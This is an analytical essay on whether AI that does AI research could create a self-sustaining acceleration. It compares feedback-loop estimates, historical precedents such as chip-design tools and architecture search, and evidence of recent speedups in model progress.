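Jones's equation has no place for AI that does research. Cunningham and colleagues add one. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. They measure each link with an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%. The loop sustains an acceleration, with no growth in staff or computing power, if

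return to research × response of research effort to AI's ability × response of AI's ability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The strength of the loop is the product of these three factors. For example, suppose the return to research is 1 and a company makes its algorithms 10% more efficient. The next improvements are harder to find, so the company needs 10% more research effort to keep its pace. If the better AI supplies all of that extra effort, the pace holds and the strength of the loop is 1. If it adds only 6% more effort, the strength is 0.6, and progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

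Weakness in any link lowers the product. Skeptics who think AI mostly speeds up coding doubt the middle link, and those who think good ideas are running out doubt the return to research.

### From 9% to 15%

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on two of the links and work out what the remaining one would have to be.

They calculate the return to research using an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff at the leading companies and the supply of AI chips have each grown at roughly that rate, so the return is about 1.

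To estimate how ability responds to efficiency, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model gains about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), so one point takes roughly 15% more compute. They assume that a 15% better algorithm is worth as much as 15% more compute, which Gundlach's evidence on scale calls into question.

If gaining one ECI point takes 15% more efficiency, it also makes further research about 15% harder, so each point has to raise research productivity by about 15% for the feedback loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

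Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. The two models are 16 points apart. If AI gave researchers no clear advantage at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and made them four times as productive by Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised productivity by about 9%. The strength of the loop is then 9/15, or 0.6.

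Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and even an accurate labor uplift would overstate the gain for research. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The table shows how much the answer changes when the inputs vary within the range of published estimates. It keeps their formula, the 16 points and the tripling of research effort. The tenfold rate of algorithmic progress comes from an Epoch AI estimate that they list, which covers all stages of model development rather than only the first.

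| How much AI has multiplied research effort | Loop strength if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Loop strength if algorithms improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's labor uplift) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1.7 (Kwa's uplift under Greenblatt's rule, with compute fixed) | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Only the combination of the highest estimate of uplift and the highest estimate of algorithmic progress passes the threshold, but the table also shows that a strength of 0.6 is not a firm upper limit. The figures may also be too high. Companies have recently given coding agents far more of their research compute, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If it is, the same algorithmic progress implies a lower return.

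Naam (2026), a futurist and novelist, is more skeptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2. Naam is probably using the same theory, because Naam's chart of the loop cites a model from the Elasticity Institute, to which Cunningham and all the co-authors belong. Different inputs alone can explain the gap. Replacing the staff survey with Kwa's estimate and allowing for fixed compute lowers the strength from 0.6 to 0.2, the top of Naam's range (see the bottom row of the table). Naam also relies on data from OpenAI, while the 0.6 is based on a survey at Anthropic.

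Cotra's tenfold uplift would not necessarily push the loop over the threshold. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, ten times the labor multiplies research effort by only 3.2, less than the fourfold figure behind the 0.6.

### Why the average may understate the present

The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the gain per point has almost certainly risen. Cunningham and colleagues note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If models gained 8 of the 16 points in those months, each point was worth about 15%, right at the threshold. The 8 points are an assumption, and staff reports are unreliable, but the example shows that the current gain per point could be well above the 9% average.

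There is little direct evidence of diminishing returns inside the companies. According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment of Anthropic found no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration. But agents quickly ran out of easy improvements to the NanoGPT training code, which Cunningham and colleagues compare to picking the apples on the low branches and then finding few others within reach. Anthropic's research covers many more problems than a single training program, so its agents may have more easy improvements to find.

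### Narrow skills and growth spurts

The feedback loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, and a single measure of AI's ability hides the possibility that this skill may not carry over to other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which contribute to algorithmic research, from broad capabilities, which produce most economic value. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones keep improving at their old pace or level off, for example because AI lacks data about ordinary jobs. They expect progress on verifiable tasks to accelerate sooner than progress in broad capabilities.

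For timelines to transformative AI, whether gains in narrow skills carry over to other work matters more than the exact strength of the loop. With a loop strength of 1.2 in narrow skills, AI could become extraordinarily good at optimizing training code and still be unable to run a sales team. Cunningham and colleagues note that this gap may not be permanent, because a narrow system optimizing for benchmark scores might find a much more efficient way for models to learn.

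Ord also points out that METR's time horizon could rise to infinity if a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the benchmark while still lacking creativity or the ability to keep learning. A forecaster might then mistake mastery of one family of tasks for the start of an intelligence explosion.

An acceleration can also end because AI improves some parts of model development but not others. If training a model consists of two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one, overall efficiency can at most double, by Amdahl's law. Overall efficiency may appear to accelerate while the cost of the improving process is falling quickly. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think AI progress will very likely have them. A spurt ends sooner if the improving part has little room to improve, as with code that already uses half of a chip's capacity. The spurt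 resumes if AI learns to improve the other part too.

### Loops outside the laboratory

The calibration also leaves out some feedback that would make the loop stronger. Better AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening at individual companies, but they leave it out of their numbers partly because it works more slowly than the research loop. This feedback also depends on people outside the companies. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

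Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the gain that AI brings to research with the rate at which research gets harder, and finds a threshold much like that of Cunningham and colleagues. Burtsev then extends the model to several laboratories that read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools. Suppose two laboratories each have a loop strength of 0.6, and advances at each feed into research at the other with a strength of 0.5. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined strength is 1.1. An estimate made for Anthropic could therefore understate the strength of the loop across the industry, although secrecy between companies weakens the effect.

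### The case that full automation would tip the balance

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson present the best-known optimistic estimate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask what would happen if AI could do all AI research and the supply of chips stopped growing.

They illustrate the possibilities with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. At first the company's chips can run only one such researcher, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run two researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the following doubling requires:

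| | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 2, then 6, then 18 | 2, then 3, then 4.5 |
| Progress stays steady | 2, then 4, then 8 | 2, then 2, then 2 |
| Progress speeds up | 2, then 3, then 4.5 | 2, then 1.5, then 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. Progress still speeds up in the bottom row because the number of papers needed rises by half each time, while the number of researchers doubles. If the pattern continued without limit, efficiency would reach infinity after eight months.

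Eth and Davidson define the return to research as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress speeds up if the return is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Eth and Davidson rely on Epoch AI's estimates, whose central values are 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing systems, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They give the most weight to computer vision, for which the estimates range from 0.8 to 2.4.

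Eth and Davidson then raise their best guess for the return to between 1 and 4, because two further effects might each double it. Other advances, such as better tools built around a model, multiply the gains from better training, and software also gives models entirely new abilities that efficiency figures miss. But since the measured progress took place while computing power was growing rapidly, they lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. That range lies on both sides of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. They consider such an acceleration "at least decently likely" but say that nobody can be confident either way.

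This conclusion conflicts less with that of Cunningham and colleagues than it first appears, since their return of 1 falls inside the same range. The two analyses differ mainly in the other two links. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so those links multiply to 1 and only the return matters. In 2026, with people still doing much of the work, the links multiply to at most 0.6 on the central calibration. Eth and Davidson therefore describe a later stage, and a loop that is too weak today could pass the threshold as automation nears completion.

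There are two reasons to expect the feedback loop to be weaker than Epoch AI's estimates suggest. First, the estimates count researchers but not the computers they use. If faster computers caused part of the progress, research effort grew faster than the number of researchers, and the true return to research effort is lower than estimated. Second, a company with a fixed number of chips would have more and more researchers competing to run experiments on them, which matters a great deal if compute and labor are complements.

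Eth and Davidson accept that the return must eventually fall to zero, because there is some physical limit to how far software can improve on a fixed set of chips. They see no reason for that limit to lie just above the level of human researchers. They also infer that early automation makes an explosion more likely, since more room for improvement would remain.

### How long each cycle takes

Equations like Jones's treat improvement as continuous, but a company benefits from a better AI researcher only after it has designed, trained and tested one. Ord calls the time each trip around the loop takes the generation time. It ranges from seconds for an AI that rewrites the software around itself, to months for a new main training run, to decades for a new way of manufacturing chips.

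Ord proves that AI's ability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough. Bigger improvements in each cycle do not help, since a finite number of finite steps never adds up to infinity. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI runs the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling in speed takes two years, the faster AI needs one year for the next, then six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings are complete after four years.

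Generation times almost certainly have a minimum. If each doubling in Eth and Davidson's example of accelerating progress required a newly trained model, and no model could be trained in less than a month, the first three doublings would still take 4.6 months, but every later one would take a month. Instead of reaching infinity in the eighth month, software would become about 1,000 times as efficient by the end of the first year, then improve about 4,000-fold a year until it neared some other limit. A minimum generation time therefore rules out a mathematical singularity but still allows changes that would be hard to tell from one.

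Eth and Davidson think that companies could shorten training runs as algorithms improve. With a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, for example, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. They add that companies would prefer shorter runs during very fast progress because models would soon be out of date. Training runs of several months are therefore a weaker obstacle than they seem, though testing, safety checks and human approval also take time in each cycle.

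Ord also warns that an estimate of the loop's strength cannot show for certain whether growth will explode. That depends on the whole future relationship between AI's ability and its rate of improvement, and a measurement covers only a small part of it. A strength above 1 is only some evidence for an explosion, and a strength below 1 is only some evidence against one. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after would not prove that an explosion had begun either, because if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, AI's ability would rise faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity.

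### How a weak loop still brings dates forward

AI could shorten its own timeline without an intelligence explosion. Ord notes that research running at a constant ten times its old speed would deliver a decade of progress every year. Burtsev points out that rapid progress doesn't show that the feedback loop has passed its threshold, because it can also come from more people and chips.

A loop with a strength below 1 amplifies the growth the company gets from adding staff and chips. If the strength is 0.6, then for every 1% that staff and chips add to algorithmic efficiency, better AI adds another 0.6%. That 0.6% improves AI a little more and adds 0.36%, then 0.22%, and so on, for a total of 1%/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5%. In Jones's equation, this loop therefore multiplies the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by 2.5. Naam's estimate implies strengths of 0.1 and 0.2, which would raise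 the growth rate by 11% and 25%.

These long-run gains take time to build, because AI has to improve before it can contribute more. The table assumes that *λ* and *β* are both 1, that staff and chips continue to triple research effort each year, and that the loop starts now and stays at a constant strength.

| Strength of the loop | Pace after one year, compared with no loop | Long-run pace | Time to make six years' worth of algorithmic progress |
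|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 times | 1.11 times | 5.5 years |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 1.25 times | 5.0 years |
| 0.6 | 1.67 times | 2.5 times | 3.2 years |
| 0.8 | 2.1 times | 5 times | 2.4 years |
| 1.0 | 3 times | keeps rising | 1.8 years |

If *λ* and *β* are both 0.5, the return to research is the same, but the gains take twice as long to build. In that case, with a feedback strength of 0.6, the pace would be only 1.34 times as fast after one year.

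On these assumptions, the difference between the two skeptical estimates shifts the timeline by about two years. At 0.1 to 0.2, six years of algorithmic progress arrives six months to a year early, which is small compared with the uncertainty in any forecast. At 0.6, it arrives almost three years early, even though the loop is well short of sustaining itself. Going from 0.8 to the threshold saves only about another seven months. Knowing whether the loop reaches the threshold is much more useful for forecasting what happens after AI research is automated than for forecasting when it will be automated.

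The table overstates the time saved in one respect. Algorithms account for only part of AI progress, and the feedback loop does not directly speed up the growth of training compute. If half of all progress comes from larger training runs that continue to grow at their old pace, six years of progress takes about four years at a strength of 0.6, and 5.5 to 5.7 years at Naam's strengths. Larger training runs would also shorten these times by making the automated researchers better, which the calculation leaves out.

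The amplification also depends on continued growth in staff and chips. If a company stopped adding staff and chips, its progress would slow, and a loop with a strength of 0.6 would only make the slowdown more gradual. A skeptic who thinks that spending on AI cannot keep tripling therefore has a reason to doubt the faster dates, however good AI becomes at research.

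## What earlier research tools did to the pace of science

Earlier tools also made research tasks much faster. Computers took over calculation, the internet let researchers read scientific papers without going to a library, and chip-design software lays out circuits that engineers once drew by hand. Deep-learning frameworks such as PyTorch automatically calculate the derivatives needed to train a neural network. Yet measured progress in the fields that adopted these tools did not visibly speed up, and some skeptics expect the same of AI.

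The economist Charles Jones applies this argument to the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, and American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. Jones attributes this to "weak links", slow tasks that limit total output, as in the bottleneck formula. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) makes the same point by imagining a forecaster in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become. That forecaster might well have expected most workers to be obsolete by now.

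A more recent example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. Blekhman recalls in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, described it as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". Taken literally, that is far more research than all biologists have ever done. Biology did not advance by anything like that much, because working out a protein's shape is one of many steps in biological research.

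Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) found that many measures of progress in AI, including benchmark scores, grew at roughly constant exponential rates over long periods. Publications and patents doubled every ten years while computing power doubled every two, so each doubling of output accompanied a 32-fold rise in computing power. Such steady growth makes it unlikely that progress jumped suddenly when deep-learning frameworks spread in the mid-2010s.

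### Chip-design software

Chip design is the closest precedent for AI that helps to build AI, because engineers design the next generation of chips on computers that run on the current one. Their software, called electronic design automation, turns a description of what a circuit should do into a layout of transistors and wires. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that the computer industry has therefore been improving itself for decades, with machines doing more of the work in each generation.

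The chip industry measures design productivity by the number of transistors one engineer designs in a month. Its joint forecasting group, ITRS, used this measure in *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001) to estimate that a chip for a handheld organizer cost about $15 million to design, and would have cost $342 million without the advances in design tools since 1993. Later estimates from the same forecasting effort appear in Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost* and in Kahng, Lee and Li's *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology*.

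| Chip | Design cost | Cost without newer tools | Tools left out | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld organizer, 2001 | $15 million | $342 million | 1993–2001 | 23 |
| Portable consumer device, 2011 | $40 million | $7.7 billion | 1993–2009 | 190 |
| Portable consumer device, 2013 | $45 million | $1 billion | after 2000 | 22 |

These savings are hypothetical, since no company would have paid $7.7 billion to design such a chip. Kahng (2018) adds in *Reducing Time and Effort in IC Implementation* that the cost model always assumed enough new tools to keep costs in the tens of millions of dollars, and that the industry "badly diverged" from that path. The tools clearly saved a lot of labor, but the exact multiples are not very reliable.

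Chip companies used most of the saving from design tools to design bigger chips. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, recounts that the industry group SEMATECH warned in 1997 that manufacturing capability was growing about 40% a year and design productivity only about 20%. Closing that gap by hiring would have required design teams to grow about 17% a year, or nearly fivefold in a decade.

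In 2013 Mentor Graphics, a maker of chip-design software that Siemens later bought, reported that the number of design engineers on a typical project had barely risen in five years, although designs kept growing at the pace of Moore's law. If chips doubled in size every two years, each designer was handling almost six times as many transistors at the end of those five years as at the start. Mentor credited this partly to automation and partly to the reuse of existing circuit blocks.

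The number of verification engineers, who check before manufacture that a design does what it should, rose. According to ITRS, microprocessor teams already had twice as many of them as designers in 2001. SemiWiki's *The state of IC and ASIC functional verification* describes a later survey, which found that an average project had about 12 of each at its peak. Verification had taken about 70% of project time since 2008, and designers spent 49% of their time on it. Faster design had moved much of the work to checking, and AI agents now do the same when researchers have to review their code.

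Chip verification has not kept up with chip design. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens, 2026) reports that only 5% of projects got a working chip from their first manufacturing attempt, down from 14.4% in 2024. More ambitious chips could explain some of the drop.

Chip design is a fairly discouraging precedent for the feedback loop. Design productivity that grows 20% a year rises almost 40-fold in two decades. Faster computers helped produce that growth, yet chips improved at a steady exponential pace, as they would if the loop's strength were below 1. But manufacturing also limited chip progress, so we can't tell from this case what better design tools would do in a field where design is the main constraint.

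### Automated architecture search

Machine learning researchers have tried before to automate their own design work. In 2016 researchers at Google built a system in which one neural network proposed layouts for others, specifying the kinds of layers, their sizes and how they connect. The system trained a network with each layout and used its accuracy to guide the next proposals. The journalist Tom Simonite reported that the search used as many as 800 graphics processors at once, and that the results excited Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai hoped that within three to five years hundreds of thousands of developers would be able to design networks, which only a few people with PhDs could do at the time.

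The first search trained about 12,800 candidate networks. The best had an error rate of 3.65% on a standard image-recognition test, 0.09 percentage points lower than that of a similar network designed by hand. Other researchers soon found ways to search with far less computing, and some of the resulting image models became popular. But researchers also found that picking network layouts at random from the same options often did almost as well, so much of the credit belonged to the people who had chosen the options.

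The following year, researchers at Google designed the Transformer by hand. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it improved efficiency 352-fold. The 2016 search could not have found it, because its options for image networks were mainly filter sizes and connections between layers, and did not include attention, the Transformer's central mechanism. In 2017, automated search did pick out Swish, a mathematical function that many language models now use in some form, although people had proposed it independently. Ten years after the first search, companies still employ people to design their models.

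Today's agents are much less restricted than architecture search was, since they can write any code, read the literature and change the training data as well as the architecture. Every component of the solutions that models produced in *TasteVal* had already appeared in published work, which suggests that agents can now draw on the whole literature but perhaps not yet go far beyond it. They still have to train a model to test most ideas, as Google's system did, and a company still has to pay for the chips.

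### More papers, narrower topics

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument to science as a whole. They describe a "production-progress paradox" in which the number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 while progress stayed constant or slowed. They compare AI that speeds up the writing of papers to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

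Their evidence that progress has not kept up comes from several studies of science:

- The share of papers and patents that "disrupt" earlier work has fallen, leaving the number of breakthroughs roughly constant.
- The number of unique phrases in paper titles grew until the early 2000s, then stagnated.
- Scientists judged Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s about equally important, despite huge growth in funding.
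- In 1970, 90% of the papers behind that year's Nobel Prizes were less than 20 years old. By 2015, only 50% were.

Nicholas Bloom's group found a similar pattern in economic data. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the usual explanation, that scientists have already made the easy discoveries, because new fields keep opening up. They suspect that publishing too many papers slows science. Readers can follow only so many, so as more are published, attention shifts toward famous work, and search tools such as Google Scholar seem to reinforce this. If they are right, AI that writes more papers could slow science. This problem affects an AI company less, since it can test a new training method and adopt it without persuading a whole field.

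Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about errors. They collected flaws in over 600 papers that used machine learning, across 30 fields. Another group reviewed more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI and found no tool that was clinically useful.

The largest direct study of AI's effects on scientists, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), covered 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, then compared the scientists who wrote them with the rest. Those who used AI published about three times as many papers a year, received 4.84 times the citations and led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

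Hao and colleagues found that papers that used AI collectively covered a narrower range of topics. On a map that places similar topics close together, batches of these papers covered 4.63% less area than batches of other papers. Scientists also engaged with one another 22% less in follow-up work. Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers toward topics that already have plenty of data.

The narrowing is small next to the threefold rise in output, so scientists who publish much more could still cover more ground in total. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* also stresses that the findings are associations, which may reflect ambitious scientists adopting AI first. Hao and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they found the same advantages when they compared scientists with similar early careers.

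The effect sizes are less certain than they look. Kapoor and Narayanan cited a 2024 draft of the same study in Princeton University's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to two US senators' offices. In that draft, scientists who used AI published 67% more papers and led teams four years sooner. Most of the AI in the study predates language models, so the study is weak evidence of what agents will do.

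### The materials study that MIT disowned

Papers and citations are poor measures of discovery, so a study that counted discoveries attracted wide attention in November 2024. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a PhD student at MIT, described an AI tool that an American company with more than 1,000 researchers used to find new materials. According to The Decoder, he reported that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and created 17% more product innovations.

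In *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025), MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper acknowledged, agreed and said that nobody should rely on its findings. They were concerned that the paper was already influencing projections of AI's effects on science.

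The paper claimed that the company had introduced the tool to its researchers in random order, which would have separated the tool's effect from the kind of scientist who chooses to use it. It also followed discoveries through to products, which Hao's counts of papers cannot do. Optimists lost their best evidence that AI speeds up discovery in a working laboratory, and skeptics lost two useful findings. One was that the gain shrank from 44% in materials to 17% in products. The other was that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, as one would expect if human judgment were the limit. MIT's decision leaves the size of any such effect unknown.

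### Would progress have slowed without the tools?

An unchanged pace does not prove that a tool did nothing. If ideas get harder to find, better tools may supply part of the extra effort needed to keep up the old pace. For example, companies could not have afforded to design the chips of 2013 with the tools of 1993. Even with better tools, design eventually held chips back. From 2007, each new manufacturing process could fit twice as many transistors into the same area, but Kahng and colleagues report that leading products fit only 1.6 times as many, which compounds to about a fourfold gain over three generations instead of an eightfold one.

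This reply defends the value of earlier tools, but it doesn't necessarily support short timelines. Forecasters extrapolate trends from decades in which tools kept improving, so the trends already include the usual contribution from better tools. AI brings the forecast dates forward only if it raises researchers' productivity faster than earlier tools did. The evidence suggests it does. Chip designers improved by 20% a year, so they needed five years to become 2.5 times as productive. Kwa estimates that coding agents have given Anthropic's staff the same gain, much of it within about a year.

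The measures of progress are also too crude to rule out a moderate speedup. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the disruption measure classes AlphaFold as non-disruptive, so it can miss the kind of advance that AI produces. The survey of Nobel-winning discoveries stops in the 1980s, before most scientists had personal computers or the internet. Prizewinning papers may be getting older only because committees take longer to recognize good work. These measures could easily miss the effect of a tool that made science 20% faster, but not a tenfold speedup.

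### Fixed tasks and new ones

Optimists also reply that earlier tools sped up a fixed set of tasks, while AI takes on new ones each year. Spreadsheets became faster every year but never became able to choose a hypothesis. American economic data offer some support for this reply. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that the country would have lost 87% of its productivity growth through 2023 if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even if the machines already in use had kept improving as they did. Improving machines at the same tasks soon adds little to growth, because the remaining tasks limit total output.

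However, the same result weakens the contrast that optimists draw between AI and earlier tools. Businesses have been automating new tasks for more than 70 years, yet growth has stayed near 2% a year. AI could differ by taking on new tasks faster. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Their results are preliminary, and they relied on ChatGPT to list which tasks businesses automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

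In both simulations, growth speeds up slowly at first, and the bottleneck formula explains why. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, taking over 60% of researchers' time would make them only 2.5 times as fast, while taking over 90% would make them ten times as fast. One would therefore expect a long record of modest gains early in automation, whether or not AI later takes over the last tasks. The record of earlier tools is good evidence against a large speedup while people still do half the work, but much weaker evidence about what happens once they do a tenth of it.

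### Whether mathematics has sped up

Mathematics in 2026 may be the first field where the speedup is visible without elaborate measurement. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, by cpwalker, cites a January report in New Scientist that professional mathematicians were "stunned" by amateurs' progress on long-standing problems with AI. By late November, AI had helped settle the local smoothing conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Riemann hypothesis. Of the seven Millennium problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000, mathematicians had solved only one before 2026, the Poincaré conjecture, about two decades earlier.

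A list of famous problems is a selective measure, since AI companies have good reason to aim their models at problems that make headlines. Much of mathematicians' work is inventing concepts and deciding which questions matter, and nobody has yet measured whether that work is going faster. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask for understanding as well as answers, and no person has read the whole Riemann proof. But long-open problems are clearly being solved faster, and the increase is far larger than the 20% that could go unnoticed in another field.

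Weak links help to explain why mathematics came first. It needs no laboratory, and a proof checker handles verification, which takes up most of a chip project. If slow tasks limit a field, AI should speed up mathematics before chemistry or medicine. AI research falls in between, because it is also entirely digital but has to wait for training runs.

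## Whether AI progress has sped up so far

If AI is speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster than they used to. But AI companies have also been spending far more each year, and a graph of rising test scores is not enough to tell how much each has contributed.

### Why a speedup is hard to see

The main inputs to AI research have all grown at once. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The computing power used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

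The ECI rises by about the same number of points each time effective training compute doubles, where effective training compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The table's baseline is a world where each year algorithms become three times as efficient and training compute grows 4.5-fold.

| What happens | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in training compute | Speed at which the ECI rises |
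|---|---|---|---|
| The old trend continues | 3 times | 4.5 times | 1 |
| AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress | 9 times | 4.5 times | 1.4 |
| AI does nothing, but the company spends much more on training | 3 times | 13.5 times | 1.4 |
| Ideas get harder to find, and AI makes up the shortfall | 3 times | 4.5 times | 1 |

The second and third rows would produce identical graphs, although AI causes all of the acceleration in one and none of it in the other. In the last row, AI helps a great deal, but the graph shows no change.

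The table also shows that even a large speedup in algorithmic progress makes the index rise only moderately faster. According to Cotra, algorithmic progress would have to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for AI to double the overall pace while training compute grows as before.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The most direct evidence of a speedup would be a yearly record showing that algorithmic efficiency improved faster after coding agents appeared in early 2025, but nobody has published one. Anson Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024 that better algorithms for pretraining, the initial training on text, cut the computing power needed threefold each year. For all stages of model development, Parker Whitfill and co-authors estimated 3.5-fold a year in 2025, and Ho estimated tenfold in 2026.

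The estimates of 3, 3.5 and 10, in order of publication, aren't successive measurements of the same thing, so the increase may not reflect an acceleration. The 2024 estimate covers one stage of training, while the other two cover all stages. Those two still differ almost threefold, and much of that gap presumably comes from differences in method.

Calculating algorithmic efficiency requires knowing how much computing power went into each model. Cunningham and colleagues call these estimates uncertain for models released since 2024, so the evidence is weakest for the years when AI might have begun to help with AI research.

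More spending can also raise measured algorithmic progress, since some methods help more at larger scale. Gundlach's group estimated pretraining progress at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

### The acceleration of 2024

Ability scores started rising faster, but probably too early for AI to have caused the change. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, ten months before Anthropic released its first coding agent. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning.

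In another analysis, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked which best predicted data not used in the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four, apparently because of reasoning models. Epoch AI also reports that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen at a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

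This acceleration might not last. Popst argues in a forum comment that it began at least 18 months before coding tools helped researchers, and that companies may be scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget. Spending ten times as much on reinforcement learning raises the total cost by 9%, but the next tenfold increase raises it by 83%, and the one after that makes training more than five times as expensive. Progress would be fast while reinforcement learning was cheap to expand, then slow down.

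The time horizon can't easily show whether a second acceleration began in 2026, because Claude Mythos Preview had reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Some forecasters estimate longer horizons from ECI scores, but those estimates aren't independent evidence, since any change in the ECI trend also appears in them.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a step or a new slope

Anthropic tracks its models with AECI, its own version of the ECI. It fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. The later Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 1 point above the line, within the margin of error. Anthropic noted that Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview and so did not advance its frontier.

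One model above the line could mean that progress had become permanently faster, or that Anthropic had taken a single large step. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that the jump might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. Cunningham's group uses a calibration in which ability rises 6.5 points whenever training compute grows 2.7-fold. On that calibration, a model trained with about 2.4 times the expected compute would land 5.8 points above the line. Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

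Short stretches of the record are also misleading. OpenAI's o1 scored 6 points higher than o1-mini, which was released three months earlier, a rate of about 23 points a year. The next model to set a record, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came more than three months later and scored 2 points higher, a rate of about 7 points a year. Both models are part of the trend of 14 points a year.

Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. Newer models that Anthropic uses internally make that explanation harder to defend. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

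### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's eleven-week study, which had access to data on Anthropic's unreleased models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark progress had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, mostly falls after the acceleration that reasoning models brought.

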